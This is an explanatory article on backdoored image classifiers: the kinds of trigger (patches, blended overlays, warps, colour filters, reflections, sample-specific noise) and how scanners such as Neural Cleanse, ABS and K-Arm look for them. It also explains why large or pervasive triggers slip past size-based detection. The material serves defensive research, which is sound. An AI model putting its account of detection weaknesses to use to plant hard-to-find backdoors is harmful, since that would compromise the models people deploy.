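# Detecting large and pervasive backdoor triggers in image classifiers

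## What is a backdoored image classifier, and what makes its trigger large or pervasive?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, bird or ship. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into a classifier. The classifier works as its users expect on ordinary pictures, but when a picture has a particular pattern or alteration, called the trigger, the classifier assigns it to a class that the attacker chose in advance. Many researchers call a backdoor a "trojan".

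Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into ten classes and gets nearly all of them right. But when someone adds a small white square to the top-left corner of a cat photograph, the classifier's answer changes from "cat" to "bird". The square is the trigger, cat (the picture's true class) is the victim class, and bird is the target class. A more serious example, from *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020), is a face-authentication system that lets in anyone who wears a certain accessory.

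A backdoored classifier $f$ assigns a clean image $x$ to its true class $y$, but assigns the same image to a target class $t$ after a function $F$ puts the trigger into it. In slightly simplified notation from *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022), $f(x) = y$ and $f(F(x)) = t$. This definition does not restrict $F$, which can stamp a square on the image, tint the whole image or bend it slightly. Most of the difficulty in finding backdoors comes from this freedom.

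A backdoor is universal if the white square makes the classifier label pictures of every class as "bird". It is label-specific if the square works only on cats, so that a dog with a white square is still classified as a dog. Someone searching for a backdoor in a ten-class classifier has ten possible targets to check if it is universal, but ninety ordered pairs of victim and target classes if it is label-specific. With the 43 kinds of traffic sign in a common German benchmark, there are 1,806 pairs.

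A backdoored model is measured by its benign accuracy, the share of clean test images it classifies correctly, and its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered images it assigns to the target class. If 990 of 1,000 triggered cat images are classified as birds, the target class, the ASR is 99%. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, including cat and bird. Their clean network classified 94.7% of the test images correctly. A version with a patch backdoor classified 94.5% correctly and had an ASR of 100%, and a version whose trigger is a faint overlaid image classified 94.3% correctly and had an ASR of 99.8%. These accuracies are so close to the clean network's that an ordinary accuracy test would not alert a buyer to either backdoor.

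A high ASR is not guaranteed. Tajalli and colleagues retrained one model from several random starting points, using a slight warping of the image as the trigger, and its ASR ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. The same trigger reached only 22% on a small vision transformer, a different design of network. In evaluations of detection methods, missing a backdoor that mostly does not work is therefore weak evidence against a method.

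### What the defender has, and what the defender must decide

A scanner is a method that inspects a trained model and decides whether it contains a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research agency IARPA on its TrojAI programme, points out that many organisations acquire models from vendors or public repositories, or adapt models that others have trained. These organisations often have little or no access to the original training data, but they can inspect the finished model.

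The defender has the model, including its internal weights, and a few clean samples, which are correctly labelled images without a trigger. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, assume a small set that covers every class, and give ten images per class as an example. Wang and colleagues make a similar assumption and note that a defender can collect such images from the internet. The defender has no images with the trigger and does not know whether the model has a backdoor or, if it does, which class is the victim and which is the target. In the cat example, the defender would have a ten-class model and a hundred clean photographs, none containing a white square.

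A scanner examines a model before anyone deploys it. Some other defences clean the training data, which requires access to the data and, as Wang and colleagues note, does not protect against tampering after training. Others check each incoming image while the model is in use. These can examine a real triggered image if one arrives, but by then the attack is under way, and the checks slow the system down.

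A neural network passes an image through a sequence of layers, and the layers between the image and the final class scores are its hidden layers. Most of this research studies convolutional networks, in which a hidden layer produces a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each feature map records where one learned pattern, such as an edge or a texture like fur, occurs in the image and how strongly.

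Such a network is trained by gradient-based optimisation, which calculates how to change each adjustable number, or weight, to reduce the error, moves all the weights a little in those directions, and repeats. A scanner can keep the weights fixed and use the same procedure to search for a change to the input that makes the network classify clean images of cats as birds. This search is called trigger inversion, and many scanners rely on it.

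Most scanners give each model a score and flag the model if its score exceeds a threshold. A true positive is a backdoored model that the scanner flags, a false positive is a clean model that it flags, and a false negative is a backdoored model that it passes. False positives matter because an organisation that rejects most of the clean models it receives will soon stop using the scanner. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

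ROC-AUC measures a scanner's performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A scanner with a good ROC-AUC can still make many mistakes if its user sets the threshold badly.

### What triggered images look like

The patch is the classic trigger: a small pattern that covers the original pixels in one place. Salem, Wen and colleagues, in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, illustrate it with a white square in the top-left corner of every image. A patch has a compact mathematical form, which Nguyen and Tran give as

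$$x' = x \odot (1 - m) + p \odot m$$

Here $x'$ is the triggered image, $p$ is the pattern, $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and $m$ is a mask that gives each pixel a weight from 0 to 1. The original pixel stays where the weight is 0, and the pattern replaces it where the weight is 1. For the white square, the mask is 0 nearly everywhere.

Salem and colleagues also show photographs of faces in which the patch's pattern and position both change from picture to picture, but the classifier assigns all the photographs to the same target class. Each picture still has only a small patch on it.

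A blended trigger is a second image laid faintly over the entire original. The formula above still applies, with a full-size image as the pattern and a mask that has the same low weight at every pixel. According to *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025), blending is meant to make the pattern stealthier than an opaque patch.

Sinusoidal stripes also cover the whole image. Brightness rises and falls in a regular wave from left to right, forming soft vertical bands. A traffic-sign example in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) has six waves across the picture, with an amplitude of 20. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, as in ordinary image files, that is about 8% of the full range. The example for handwritten digits uses twice that amplitude.

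A picture taken through a window often contains a pale reflection of whatever is on the photographer's side of the glass. Reflection triggers imitate this effect, which *Reflection Backdoor* (2020) produces using mathematical models of reflection. Liu and colleagues observe that the reflected scene can be as large as the picture. The result looks like a blended image, but a viewer can explain it as an ordinary reflection.

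A composite trigger is a combination of familiar objects in one scene rather than a foreign pattern. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the backdoored model classifies a cat photograph as "bird" when it also contains a butterfly. The butterfly can be much larger than a typical patch, and different kinds of butterfly work. A CIFAR-10 test in *The "Beatrix'' Resurrections* (2022) uses images that combine an aeroplane with a car, which the backdoored model also classifies as "bird".

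A colour filter changes the tones of the whole picture, like the presets on a photo-sharing app, so researchers often call these triggers "Instagram" triggers. The cat might look warmer, faded or higher in contrast. A more elaborate trigger converts the picture to another visual style, which changes almost every pixel but leaves the subject recognisable. Wang and colleagues cite an attack called DFST as an example.

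*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses warping as a trigger, moving existing pixels around without adding any colour or object. The picture looks like a print on rubber that has been stretched very slightly, by different amounts in different places. The attack applies the same pattern of displacements, called the warping field, to every image, and the backdoor is specific to that pattern. On CIFAR-10, the model assigned 99.55% of images warped this way to the target class. When the researchers warped images in other, random ways, the model gave the true class 93.55% of the time, nearly as often as for clean images.

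An input-aware trigger uses a different pattern for each image. Nguyen and Tran tested what happens when the pattern made for one image is put on another. CIFAR-10 images carrying their own patterns were assigned to the target class 99.32% of the time. When images carried patterns made for other images, the classifier labeled them correctly in 88.16% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 96.80% on traffic signs. A defender who obtained one triggered image therefore could not simply copy its trigger onto other images to test for the backdoor.

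The trigger in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020), usually called ISSBA, is faint noise added to the image. The clean and triggered cat photographs would look identical to a person. The noise is sample-specific, which the paper defines to mean that no two different images carry the same trigger.

The name "hidden trigger" is somewhat misleading because it refers to the training data, not the triggered picture. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sleeper Agent* that the trigger is absent from the training images and appears only when the attacker uses the finished model. The attacker then inserts a pattern into the image, which Liu and colleagues say has to be larger than usual because the model learned about it only indirectly.

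### Size and variation

Liu and colleagues describe the advanced triggers as "large and dynamic", two properties that can occur separately. A large trigger changes much of the image, and one that changes most or all of it is pervasive. A trigger is dynamic if its pixel changes differ from one image to the next. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a survey of the field, defines a static trigger as a fixed pattern in a fixed location.

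| Trigger | How much of the image changes | Is the change the same on every image? |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small area | Yes |
| Moving patch | A small area | No, pattern and place both vary |
| Input-aware pattern | A limited area | No, each image has its own pattern |
| Hidden trigger | More than a usual patch | It can be |
| Composite | The area of the second object, often large | No, the object varies in form and place |
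| Reflection | Up to the whole image | Only if the reflected scene is always the same |
| Blended image | The whole image | Yes, the overlay is fixed |
| Sinusoidal stripes | The whole image | Yes |
| Colour filter | The whole image | The rule is fixed, the pixel changes vary |
| Warp | Much of the image, mainly edges and textures | The rule is fixed, the pixel changes vary |
| ISSBA | The whole image, very faintly | No |

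The moving patch is small and dynamic, while the blended image and the stripes are pervasive and static. A method that detects one kind may well miss the other, so a claim that a scanner handles "advanced" triggers means little unless we know which kind it was tested on.

Filters and warps are hard to classify because the attacker applies the same rule to every image, but the resulting pixel changes depend on the image. A filter that warms the colours will turn a white cat yellowish and leave a black one almost unchanged. A warp that shifts part of the image two pixels to the left has no visible effect on a plain blue sky, but it alters a cat's whiskers. The trigger is dynamic in the sense that the difference between the clean and triggered images varies. A single transformation could reproduce it, but no single mask and pattern can.

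Wang and colleagues draw a similar distinction, calling static patterns such as coloured patches "input-space triggers" and transformations such as style changes or warps "feature-space triggers". Their feature-space category also includes ISSBA and the input-aware pattern, in which the pattern itself varies between images, not just its effect on the pixels. This grouping is useful for designing detectors that examine hidden layers, but it doesn't separate triggers that apply one rule to all images from those that create a new pattern for each.

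*Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* treats fixed triggers as a more realistic threat than triggers that vary by image, arguing that the latter require control over the training procedure, not just some of the data. That seems fair for an insider who can only alter a dataset. It is much less reassuring for people scanning a complete model they downloaded from someone who controlled its training, which the same paper names as the case where such attacks fit best. Some of these attacks also don't need that control, since the attacker in the ISSBA paper supplies only data.

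### How far each trigger moves the pixels

Tajalli and colleagues measured how much a few of these triggers change an image by comparing clean and triggered versions of the same images with several distance measures. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value), scaled here from 0 to 1. The $\ell_1$ distance is the sum of the absolute changes in all of these numbers, and the $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest absolute change in any one of them. The $\ell_1$ distance was 230 for a blended image, 46.5 for a warped one and 13.2 for one with a patch.

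The two distances in the table below come from the study, and the other two columns are calculated from them. The average is $\ell_1$ divided by 3,072. The last column also uses the study's $\ell_2$ (straight-line) distances. The square of $\ell_1/\ell_2$ equals the number of altered values if they all change by the same amount, and underestimates it otherwise.

| Trigger on CIFAR-10 | $\ell_1$ distance | Average change per value | $\ell_\infty$ distance | Values altered, rough minimum |
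|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 13.2 | 0.4% of the range | 0.811 | 22 |
| Warp | 46.5 | 1.5% | 0.173 | 1,070 |
| Blended image | 230 | 7.5% | 0.191 | 2,190 |
| Style filter (DFST) | 487 | 15.9% | 0.489 | 2,030 |

The patch is the smallest of the four triggers by $\ell_1$ norm and by far the largest by $\ell_\infty$ norm. It changes a couple of dozen values drastically, whereas the warp and the blended image change a thousand or more by modest amounts. Calling a trigger "small" is therefore ambiguous. The warp is small in that it changes no value by much, but it is spread over at least a third of the image.

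The warp and the blended image also differ substantially from each other, though both are called "pervasive". Their largest single changes are nearly equal, but the blended image changes the picture about five times as much in total. Blending affects plain and detailed areas alike, while warping does little to plain areas.

Raw distances grow with image size, so they aren't comparable across datasets. On Imagenette, whose photographs the researchers reduced to 80 by 80 pixels, the $\ell_1$ distance was 1,620 for the blended image and 225 for the warp. That is 8.4% and 1.2% per value, close to the CIFAR-10 figures. The warp was stronger on Tiny-ImageNet (64 by 64 pixels), at about 2.6% per value with a largest change of 0.35. These figures apply to particular implementations at particular strengths, and an attacker could choose others. The study's ten attacks do not include the reflection,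 stripe, composite, hidden, input-aware or ISSBA triggers, or a plain colour filter (the style filter is the closest attack tested), so the places of these triggers in the earlier table are based on descriptions.

None of these distances measures how noticeable a trigger is to a person. Nguyen and Tran asked people to tell triggered images from clean ones. The participants mistook 38.6% of the warped images for clean, compared with 8.7% for patches, 2.7% for stripes, 2.3% for reflections and 1.4% for blended images. Blending changes each pixel only modestly, yet people spotted blended images more often than patched ones. Nguyen and Tran invented the warp trigger and also chose the examples of the rival triggers, but people still caught about three in five of the warped images. Unlike the participants, however, a scanner has no triggered images to examine.

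## How does a scanner find a small fixed trigger?

Without a triggered image, a scanner has to infer from the model alone what a trigger might look like. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) introduced the best-known method, and most trigger-inversion scanners of the next few years built on it.

Suppose we want a single patch that makes a ten-class model answer "bird" for every picture. In a clean model the patch has to be fairly large, because it must outweigh the wheels of a truck or the hull of a ship. A model with a universal backdoor has a shortcut, since the attacker's small white square is enough. Let $\delta_i$ be the size of the smallest patch that sends images of all the other classes to class $i$, and let $|T|$ be the size of the attacker's trigger for target class $t$. Wang, Yao and colleagues expect that

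$$\delta_t \le |T| \ll \min_{i \ne t} \delta_i$$

A patch that makes the classifier output the attacker's target class exists almost by definition, since the attacker's trigger is one. The scanner also relies on the assumption that this trigger is much smaller than the patch any other class would need.

### A search for every class

Neural Cleanse describes a trigger with the same formula as the patch in the previous section, a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$, but here both are unknown. The scanner picks a class $t$, treats it as a possible target, and looks for the mask and pattern that solve

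$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \ \ell\big(t,\ f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p)\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X$$

$X$ is the defender's set of clean images, and $f$ here is the model's probability for each class. The first term, $\ell$, is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of class $t$. It is about 4.6 when the probability of "bird" is 1% and about 0.01 when it is 99%, so reducing it raises the probability of "bird" for the patched images.

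The second term is the size penalty. In it, $|m|$ is the $\ell_1$ norm of the mask, the sum of all its weights. If every weight is 0 or 1, this is the number of pixels the pattern replaces, so a 4-by-4 square has size 16. The search allows weights in between because gradient-based optimisation requires quantities that can change gradually.

The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search penalizes mask size. If it is too low, the search returns a big patch that works, and if it is too high, a tiny one that does not. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search to keep the mask as small as possible while more than 99% of the clean images are classified as $t$ once the patch is applied. The scanner repeats the search for each class, so a ten-class model yields ten candidate triggers.

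Finding a trigger that works isn't enough to show that a model has a backdoor, because the search nearly always finds one. The evidence has to come from the trigger's size. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) tested Neural Cleanse on classifiers adapted from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The inverted triggers worked on 99.3% to 99.6% of images, including on the clean model.

### When is a trigger abnormally small?

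The scanner compares the sizes with one another, using the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The anomaly index of class $i$, with trigger size $s_i$ and median size $\tilde{s}$, is

$$a_i = \frac{|s_i - \tilde{s}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}, \qquad \text{MAD} = \operatorname{median}_j\,|s_j - \tilde{s}|$$

If the sizes follow a bell curve, $1.4826 \times \text{MAD}$ estimates their standard deviation, so the constant 1.4826 puts the index in units of standard deviations. The scanner flags a class if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median, so it does not flag classes with unusually large triggers.

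The following example uses invented numbers for a ten-class model.

| Class | Trigger size | Distance from the median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 15 | 56 | 5.4 |
| Cat | 60 | 11 | 1.1 |
| Deer | 64 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Dog | 66 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Horse | 70 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Frog | 72 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Car | 75 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Truck | 78 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Ship | 80 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Aeroplane | 85 | 14 | 1.3 |

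The median size is 71, halfway between 70 and 72. The median of the distances is 7, and $1.4826 \times 7$ is about 10.38. Bird's index is $56 / 10.38$, or about 5.4. This is well above the cut-off of 2, so the scanner reports a backdoor with bird as its target. For these ten classes, the cut-off corresponds to a trigger size of about 50.

One extreme value barely changes the median and the MAD, so they work better here than the mean and standard deviation. The outlier lowers the mean to 66.5 and raises the standard deviation to about 19, so bird would be only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean.

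Wang, Yao and colleagues describe a class with an index above 2 as having a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. That is less reassuring when a model has many classes. On a bell curve about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the centre, which would be roughly 29 classes in a model with 1,283. In their backdoored face-recognition model of that size, the scanner flagged the true target and 23 innocent classes. (In the clean version of the model it flagged none, so the bell curve is only a rough guide.)

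### How well did it work?

The original tests covered six backdoored models and their clean counterparts, which classified handwritten digits, traffic signs or faces. Four of the backdoored models had a white square as the trigger, in the bottom right corner and covering roughly 1% of the image. The other two were face-recognition models from an earlier attack, with triggers that covered 7% of the image. All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean models were below 2.

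The inverted triggers often looked like the real ones. On traffic signs, the attacker's square had size 16, and the search recovered a patch of size 14.71 in the same place. But in one face model, the original trigger had size 3,481, while the recovered one had size 311 and was in a different position. The model had learned to respond to a wider range of patterns than the attacker's, and the search had found the smallest of them. An inverted trigger is therefore good evidence of the target class but weaker evidence of what the attacker's trigger looks like.

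An inverted trigger can still be useful for repair. Wang, Yao and colleagues put the inverted triggers on some clean images, kept the correct labels, and retrained each model for one pass over this data. The attackers' original triggers then worked at most 6.7% of the time, down from at least 97%.

Six models are too few to estimate an error rate. In *BEAGLE*, Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023) ran Neural Cleanse on 20 models with universal patch backdoors and 20 clean ones, and it classified 88% of the 40 correctly. With label-specific patches, accuracy was 53%, barely better than chance, as expected given that the standard search looks for one patch that works on every class. In the original paper, Wang, Yao and colleagues proposed searching separately for each pair of victim and target classes, and did so successfully on one digit-recognition model.

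Searching every pair is slow. The 1,283-class face model took 5.2 hours even with one search per class, and for larger models the full scan could take up to 17 days. Wang, Yao and colleagues shortened the scan by stopping all the searches early and finishing only the hundred or so with the smallest triggers. This cut the face scan to 1.3 hours, but it works only if the true target is already in that group when the searches stop.

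The three successors below each address a different weakness of the search. All three and *BEAGLE* came largely from the same group at Purdue University, so their comparisons with one another are not independent.

### ABS: looking for the neuron first

A neuron is a single unit of a hidden layer, which produces one number, its activation, for each image. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) reasoned that training on triggered images teaches the network to treat the trigger as a very strong feature of the target class, and that one or a few neurons will come to represent this feature. Their method, *ABS* (Artificial Brain Stimulation), starts by trying to find such a neuron without having the trigger.

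The scanner, ABS, runs a clean image through the model and holds every activation in one layer fixed except one neuron's, which it varies while recording the score of every class. In the paper's illustration, the neuron has an activation of 20 on clean images, and at around 70 the score of one class rises sharply. A neuron that belongs to a backdoor should do this for every image. ABS therefore takes the smallest rise each neuron produces across all the images, and ranks the neurons by the gap between the class they raise most and the runner-up. Neurons for ordinary features that several classes share rank lower as a result.

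The ten highest-ranked neurons go on to a patch search. It resembles the one in Neural Cleanse, with a mask, a pattern and a penalty on size, but it tries to drive up the chosen neuron while leaving the others in its layer alone. If the mask exceeds a set maximum, an additional heavy penalty applies. ABS then puts the resulting patch on clean images that it did not use in the search and counts how many change to the target class. A high count indicates a backdoor. (ABS also has a separate search for colour filters.)

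ABS needs only one clean image per class. Neural Cleanse needs many more, because with only ten images, a small patch can easily move all of them to a class that has no backdoor. Liu, Lee and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse's detection rate on CIFAR-10, for triggers covering 6% of the picture, fell from about 67% with all 50,000 training images to 20% with one image per class. ABS is also faster when there are many classes, because it does not run a separate search for each. It scanned one 43-class traffic-sign model in 560 seconds, while Neural Cleanse took more than eight hours.

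Liu, Lee and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, far more than anyone had used before. In every backdoored model, the recovered patches changed the classification of at least 77% of the held-out images, and usually all of them. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, they report that the patches ABS recovered for patch and similar triggers had average success rates of 98% to 100%. For Neural Cleanse with the full training data, they instead report the share of models whose target class it identified, mostly 60% to 78%, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. A few clean models also yielded patches that worked on 80% of images. Two of these patches resembled deer antlers, a natural trigger that made the model classify images as deer.

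The researchers also scanned 30 models from a public repository. One of these models estimates people's ages, and adding a patch to the test images made it put 88% of the faces in the 25-to-32 group. The researchers called it "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty". The evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion, because nobody knew whether anyone had tampered with the model.

ABS depends on a single neuron being enough to reveal the backdoor, and on that neuron ranking in the top ten. It did much worse in later tests on models from IARPA's TrojAI programme. In one backdoored model, the relevant neuron ranked 134th, so ABS never searched from it. ABS's ROC-AUC was 0.70 on the first round of the competition and between 0.55 and 0.57 on the next three.

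### K-Arm: searching where it pays

Those tests come from *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021). Its method, K-Arm, returns to searching over classes but doesn't finish every search. A 23-class model requires 529 searches, one for each of the 23 possible universal backdoors and one for each of the 506 ordered pairs of classes. Neural Cleanse could not complete them for one such model in 15 hours.

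K-Arm divides its effort among searches as a gambler might divide money among slot machines ("arms"), trying to find which pays best without wasting too much on the others. Each search is an arm, and a round on an arm means finding a smaller trigger than before that still changes the classification of at least 99% of the images. After two warm-up rounds on every arm, the scanner usually picks the arm with the best score, which is high if its trigger is already small or has been shrinking quickly. But 30% of the time it picks at random, so an arm with a slow start can still recover. Shen and colleagues found that this matters, because the true target had the smallest trigger in only 60% to 70% of backdoored models after the warm-up, but in about 90% by the end.

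A pre-screening step that takes little compute removes most arms before the warm-up. When an attacker trains a model to classify any picture containing the trigger as "bird", the model also tends to score "bird" somewhat higher on clean pictures. K-Arm keeps only the classes whose scores are consistently in the top quarter, and this left about 20 classes in a 1,000-class model.

The third component deals with classes that look alike. In a clean model, a small patch may turn one traffic sign into another because the signs differ only in their central symbol, and an equally small patch will usually turn the second sign into the first. A planted label-specific backdoor tends to work in one direction only. For example, a small patch may turn cats into birds when it takes a large one to turn birds into cats. K-Arm searches in both directions and prioritises pairs with a large difference in patch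 size. On the training models of TrojAI rounds 2 to 4, this raised accuracy from 75–80% to 89–91%, with an average scan time of under six minutes per model.

K-Arm leaves most searches unfinished, so it doesn't have a complete set of trigger sizes to check for an outlier. Instead, it counts the smallest inverted trigger as evidence of a backdoor if it is no larger than a fixed bound. Shen and colleagues set this bound at a mask size of 300 for TrojAI images, which have 50,176 pixels.

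The best evidence for K-Arm comes from IARPA's test server, which scored entries on models without competitors knowing which ones had backdoors. K-Arm's ROC-AUC was 0.90 or 0.91 in all four rounds, and it ranked first in two and second in the other two. But Cheng and colleagues point out that the organisers announced the kinds of trigger and their range of sizes before each round. A defender with a model from an unknown source would have to choose the size bound without that information.

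### A better optimiser

*Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen et al., 2022) keeps the scanning strategy and changes the search itself. Neural Cleanse multiplies the mask by the pattern and adjusts both at once, so each interferes with the other. Where the mask's weight is close to 0, changing the pattern barely affects the image, so the optimiser gets little information about which colour would help. It can settle on a poor solution with many faint changes, none of which it can remove without making the trigger less effective.

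Their method drops the mask. Each colour value of each pixel gets two adjustable numbers, $b^+$ for making it brighter and $b^-$ for making it darker:

$$x' = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(x + \tfrac{255}{2}\big(\tanh b^{+} + 1\big) - \tfrac{255}{2}\big(\tanh b^{-} + 1\big)\right)$$

The function $\tanh$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from $-1$ to $1$ and is nearly flat at both ends, so each of the two terms runs from 0 to 255 and tends to settle near one of those limits. "Clip" keeps the result within the valid brightness range. With two curves, "no change" is on a flat part of both, so most pixels can stay unchanged. A single curve from $-255$ to $255$ would be simpler, but it is steepest at "no change", so the search would be unlikely to settle there. As before, a penalty on the total change keeps the trigger small.

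Tao and colleagues compared their method with Neural Cleanse on a model trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each method searched for a trigger that would make the model classify sea turtles as kangaroos. Neural Cleanse's trigger changed about 27,000 pixels, more than half the picture, and worked on 28% of new turtle images. When the researchers kept only its 822 strongest pixels, the success rate fell to 22%. Their own method's trigger also changed 822 pixels but worked on 70% of the images, and the search took about four minutes, compared with nine for Neural Cleanse.

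This was a normally trained model, so the turtle-to-kangaroo pattern is a natural trigger. A better optimiser shrinks triggers for innocent classes as well as for the attacker's target, so it improves detection only if it shrinks the planted ones more. The gain for scanning was modest. Replacing the old search with the new one raised K-Arm's accuracy on 300 TrojAI models by 2 percentage points, from a level already near 90%. The results were more surprising on four public models with the warping backdoor, where the new search raised Neural Cleanse's anomaly indices from between 1.0 and 1.7 to between 2.3 and 3.2, above the cut-off. The researchers attribute this to simple features, such as curly lines, that the models had learned during training and that a compact pattern can reproduce.

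### Why they all look for something small

All four searches penalise trigger size and treat a small trigger as the sign of a backdoor. The usual justification is that attackers want to go unnoticed. Wang, Yao and colleagues write that a trigger "should be reasonably small to avoid detection", and Shen and colleagues restrict their threat model to triggers of limited size for the same reason, leaving composite and filter triggers for later work. This assumption was reasonable in 2019, when attacks mostly used squares, stickers and watermarks. A person is also more likely to question a road sign with a quarter of its face covered than one with a small sticker. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) still groups Neural Cleanse with defences against compact patches that an attacker can reuse across images.

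Liu, Lee and colleagues objected early on that a trigger need not be small, because nobody sees it until the attack begins, and by then stealth may no longer matter much. Yet their own patch search limits the trigger's size, to 6% of the image when they scanned the public models. The search needs a limit because a large enough picture of a bird, pasted over a photograph of a cat, will make almost any competent classifier label the image "bird". Without one, the search would succeed for every class of every clean model.

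## Why does that search miss large and spread-out triggers?

The scanners described so far do much worse on large triggers than on small patches. Liu and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse, ABS and K-Arm classified only 50% to 70% of models correctly when the backdoors used composite, reflection or hidden triggers. Half of the models in those tests were clean, so guessing would have scored 50%.

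The search misses large and spread-out triggers for four reasons, and fixing one leaves the others in place. First, the search's formula cannot represent some triggers. Second, a large trigger doesn't stand out by its size. Third, a looser size limit lets in patterns that also fool clean models. Fourth, when the defender has only a few clean images, a patch can easily work on all of them by chance.

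### One mask and one pattern cannot express every trigger

Neural Cleanse applies the same mask $m$ and pattern $p$ to every image. Each pixel keeps a share $1-m$ of its old value and takes the rest from $p$, so two images with the same value at a pixel also get the same new value there. A warp can give them different values. For example, a warp might shift part of the picture one pixel to the left. If a pixel has a brightness of 100 in two photographs, but the pixel to its right is 40 in one and 200 in the other, the warp turns 100 into 40 in the first photograph and into 200 in the second. No choice of $m$ and $p$ can reproduce both changes. The additive search in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization* has the same limitation, because it adds the same amount at a given position in every image.

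The formula can represent only some colour filters. A filter that fades a picture towards grey fits, with a grey pattern and the same mask weight everywhere. A filter that increases contrast does not fit, because it multiplies differences in brightness by more than 1, and $1-m$ is never more than 1. A sepia filter doesn't fit either, because it calculates each new red value from the old red, green and blue values together, which the formula can't do. Reese and colleagues write that filter triggers "challenge the localization assumption" behind many inversion methods, which look for a compact patch that changes the classification.

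Even a small trigger doesn't fit the formula if its mask and pattern change from image to image, because the search allows only one of each. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the trigger covers 6% of the picture, but a fixed function calculates its pattern and position separately for each image.

This cause doesn't apply to blended images, since the formula describes them exactly. Where the formula fits a trigger poorly, detection is unreliable, but the search may still succeed because any patch that activates the backdoor is enough, even if it isn't the attacker's. In a later TrojAI test, Reese and colleagues found a patch on a traffic sign that caused the same misclassification as the filter trigger planted in the model.

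### A large trigger is not an outlier

In the ten-class example, the smallest patch that turned other images into birds had size 15, and bird's anomaly index was 5.4. Suppose the attacker had used a larger trigger and the search had returned a patch of size 58. The median size would still be 71 and the MAD would still be 7, so the index would be

$$\frac{|58 - 71|}{1.4826 \times 7} \approx 1.25$$

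This is below the cut-off of 2, so the model passes. Aeroplane, which is not the backdoor's target and has a patch of size 85, is now further from the median than bird.

When the attacker's trigger is about as large as the patches that innocent classes need, comparing sizes won't reveal it. If the trigger is larger, the search may not return anything resembling it, because an ordinary bird-like patch would cause the same misclassification at a smaller size. The scanner would then get the same result as for a clean model.

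An overlay with a weight of 0.1 at every pixel of a 224-by-224 image has a mask size of about 5,018, nearly 17 times the bound of 300 that K-Arm used on images of this size. But the search can still find a small trigger when the attacker's is large. In the face-recognition model, Neural Cleanse found a patch less than a tenth the size of the attacker's. Detection by size depends on whether the model has learned to respond to some compact part of the trigger, which the defender can't know in advance.

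Liu and colleagues tested whether a better bound would help by giving ABS the best possible bound for each test, which a real defender could not do without knowing which models had backdoors. ABS was still only 58% to 70% accurate on composite triggers and 55% to 68% on reflections. In the worst case, the "ghost effect" type of reflection on CIFAR-10, it caught 9 of 20 backdoored models and flagged 7 of 20 clean ones. The researchers conclude that size does not separate backdoored models from clean ones well.

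### A looser limit lets in natural triggers

A scanner with a fixed bound could catch the bird trigger of size 58 if its bound were raised to 60. But the smallest patch for cat in the same example has size 60, and nobody planted a backdoor for cat. The scanner would then also flag a clean model with a similar patch for cat.

Such a patch is a natural trigger, a pattern that changes how a clean model classifies images because the model associates the pattern with another class. When Liu and colleagues ran ABS on a clean CIFAR-10 model with deer as the target class, the inverted trigger resembled a deer's antlers. A model trained on ordinary photographs, without any tampering, can learn that antlers are good evidence of a deer. If someone adds an antler-like shape to a picture of a ship, the score for "deer" rises, perhaps enough for the model to classify the ship as a deer.

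In a clean ImageNet model, the middle of an inverted trigger for the class "jeans" looked like a pair of jeans. In a clean traffic-sign model, an inverted trigger resembled the symbol at the centre of the target sign. Liu and colleagues point out that a natural trigger can also work by suppressing the features of the victim class, without adding strong features of the target. If the two classes are similar, this can be enough to make the model mistake one for the other.

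Antlers and jeans are unusually easy to recognise. Most inverted triggers, including those from backdoored models, look like noise. In one test, a backdoored face-recognition model identified George H. W. Bush as George W. Bush when Barbara Bush was also in the photograph. Liu and colleagues inverted triggers for this model and for a clean one, and found both equally hard to interpret, so an analyst could not have told from the pictures which model had the backdoor.

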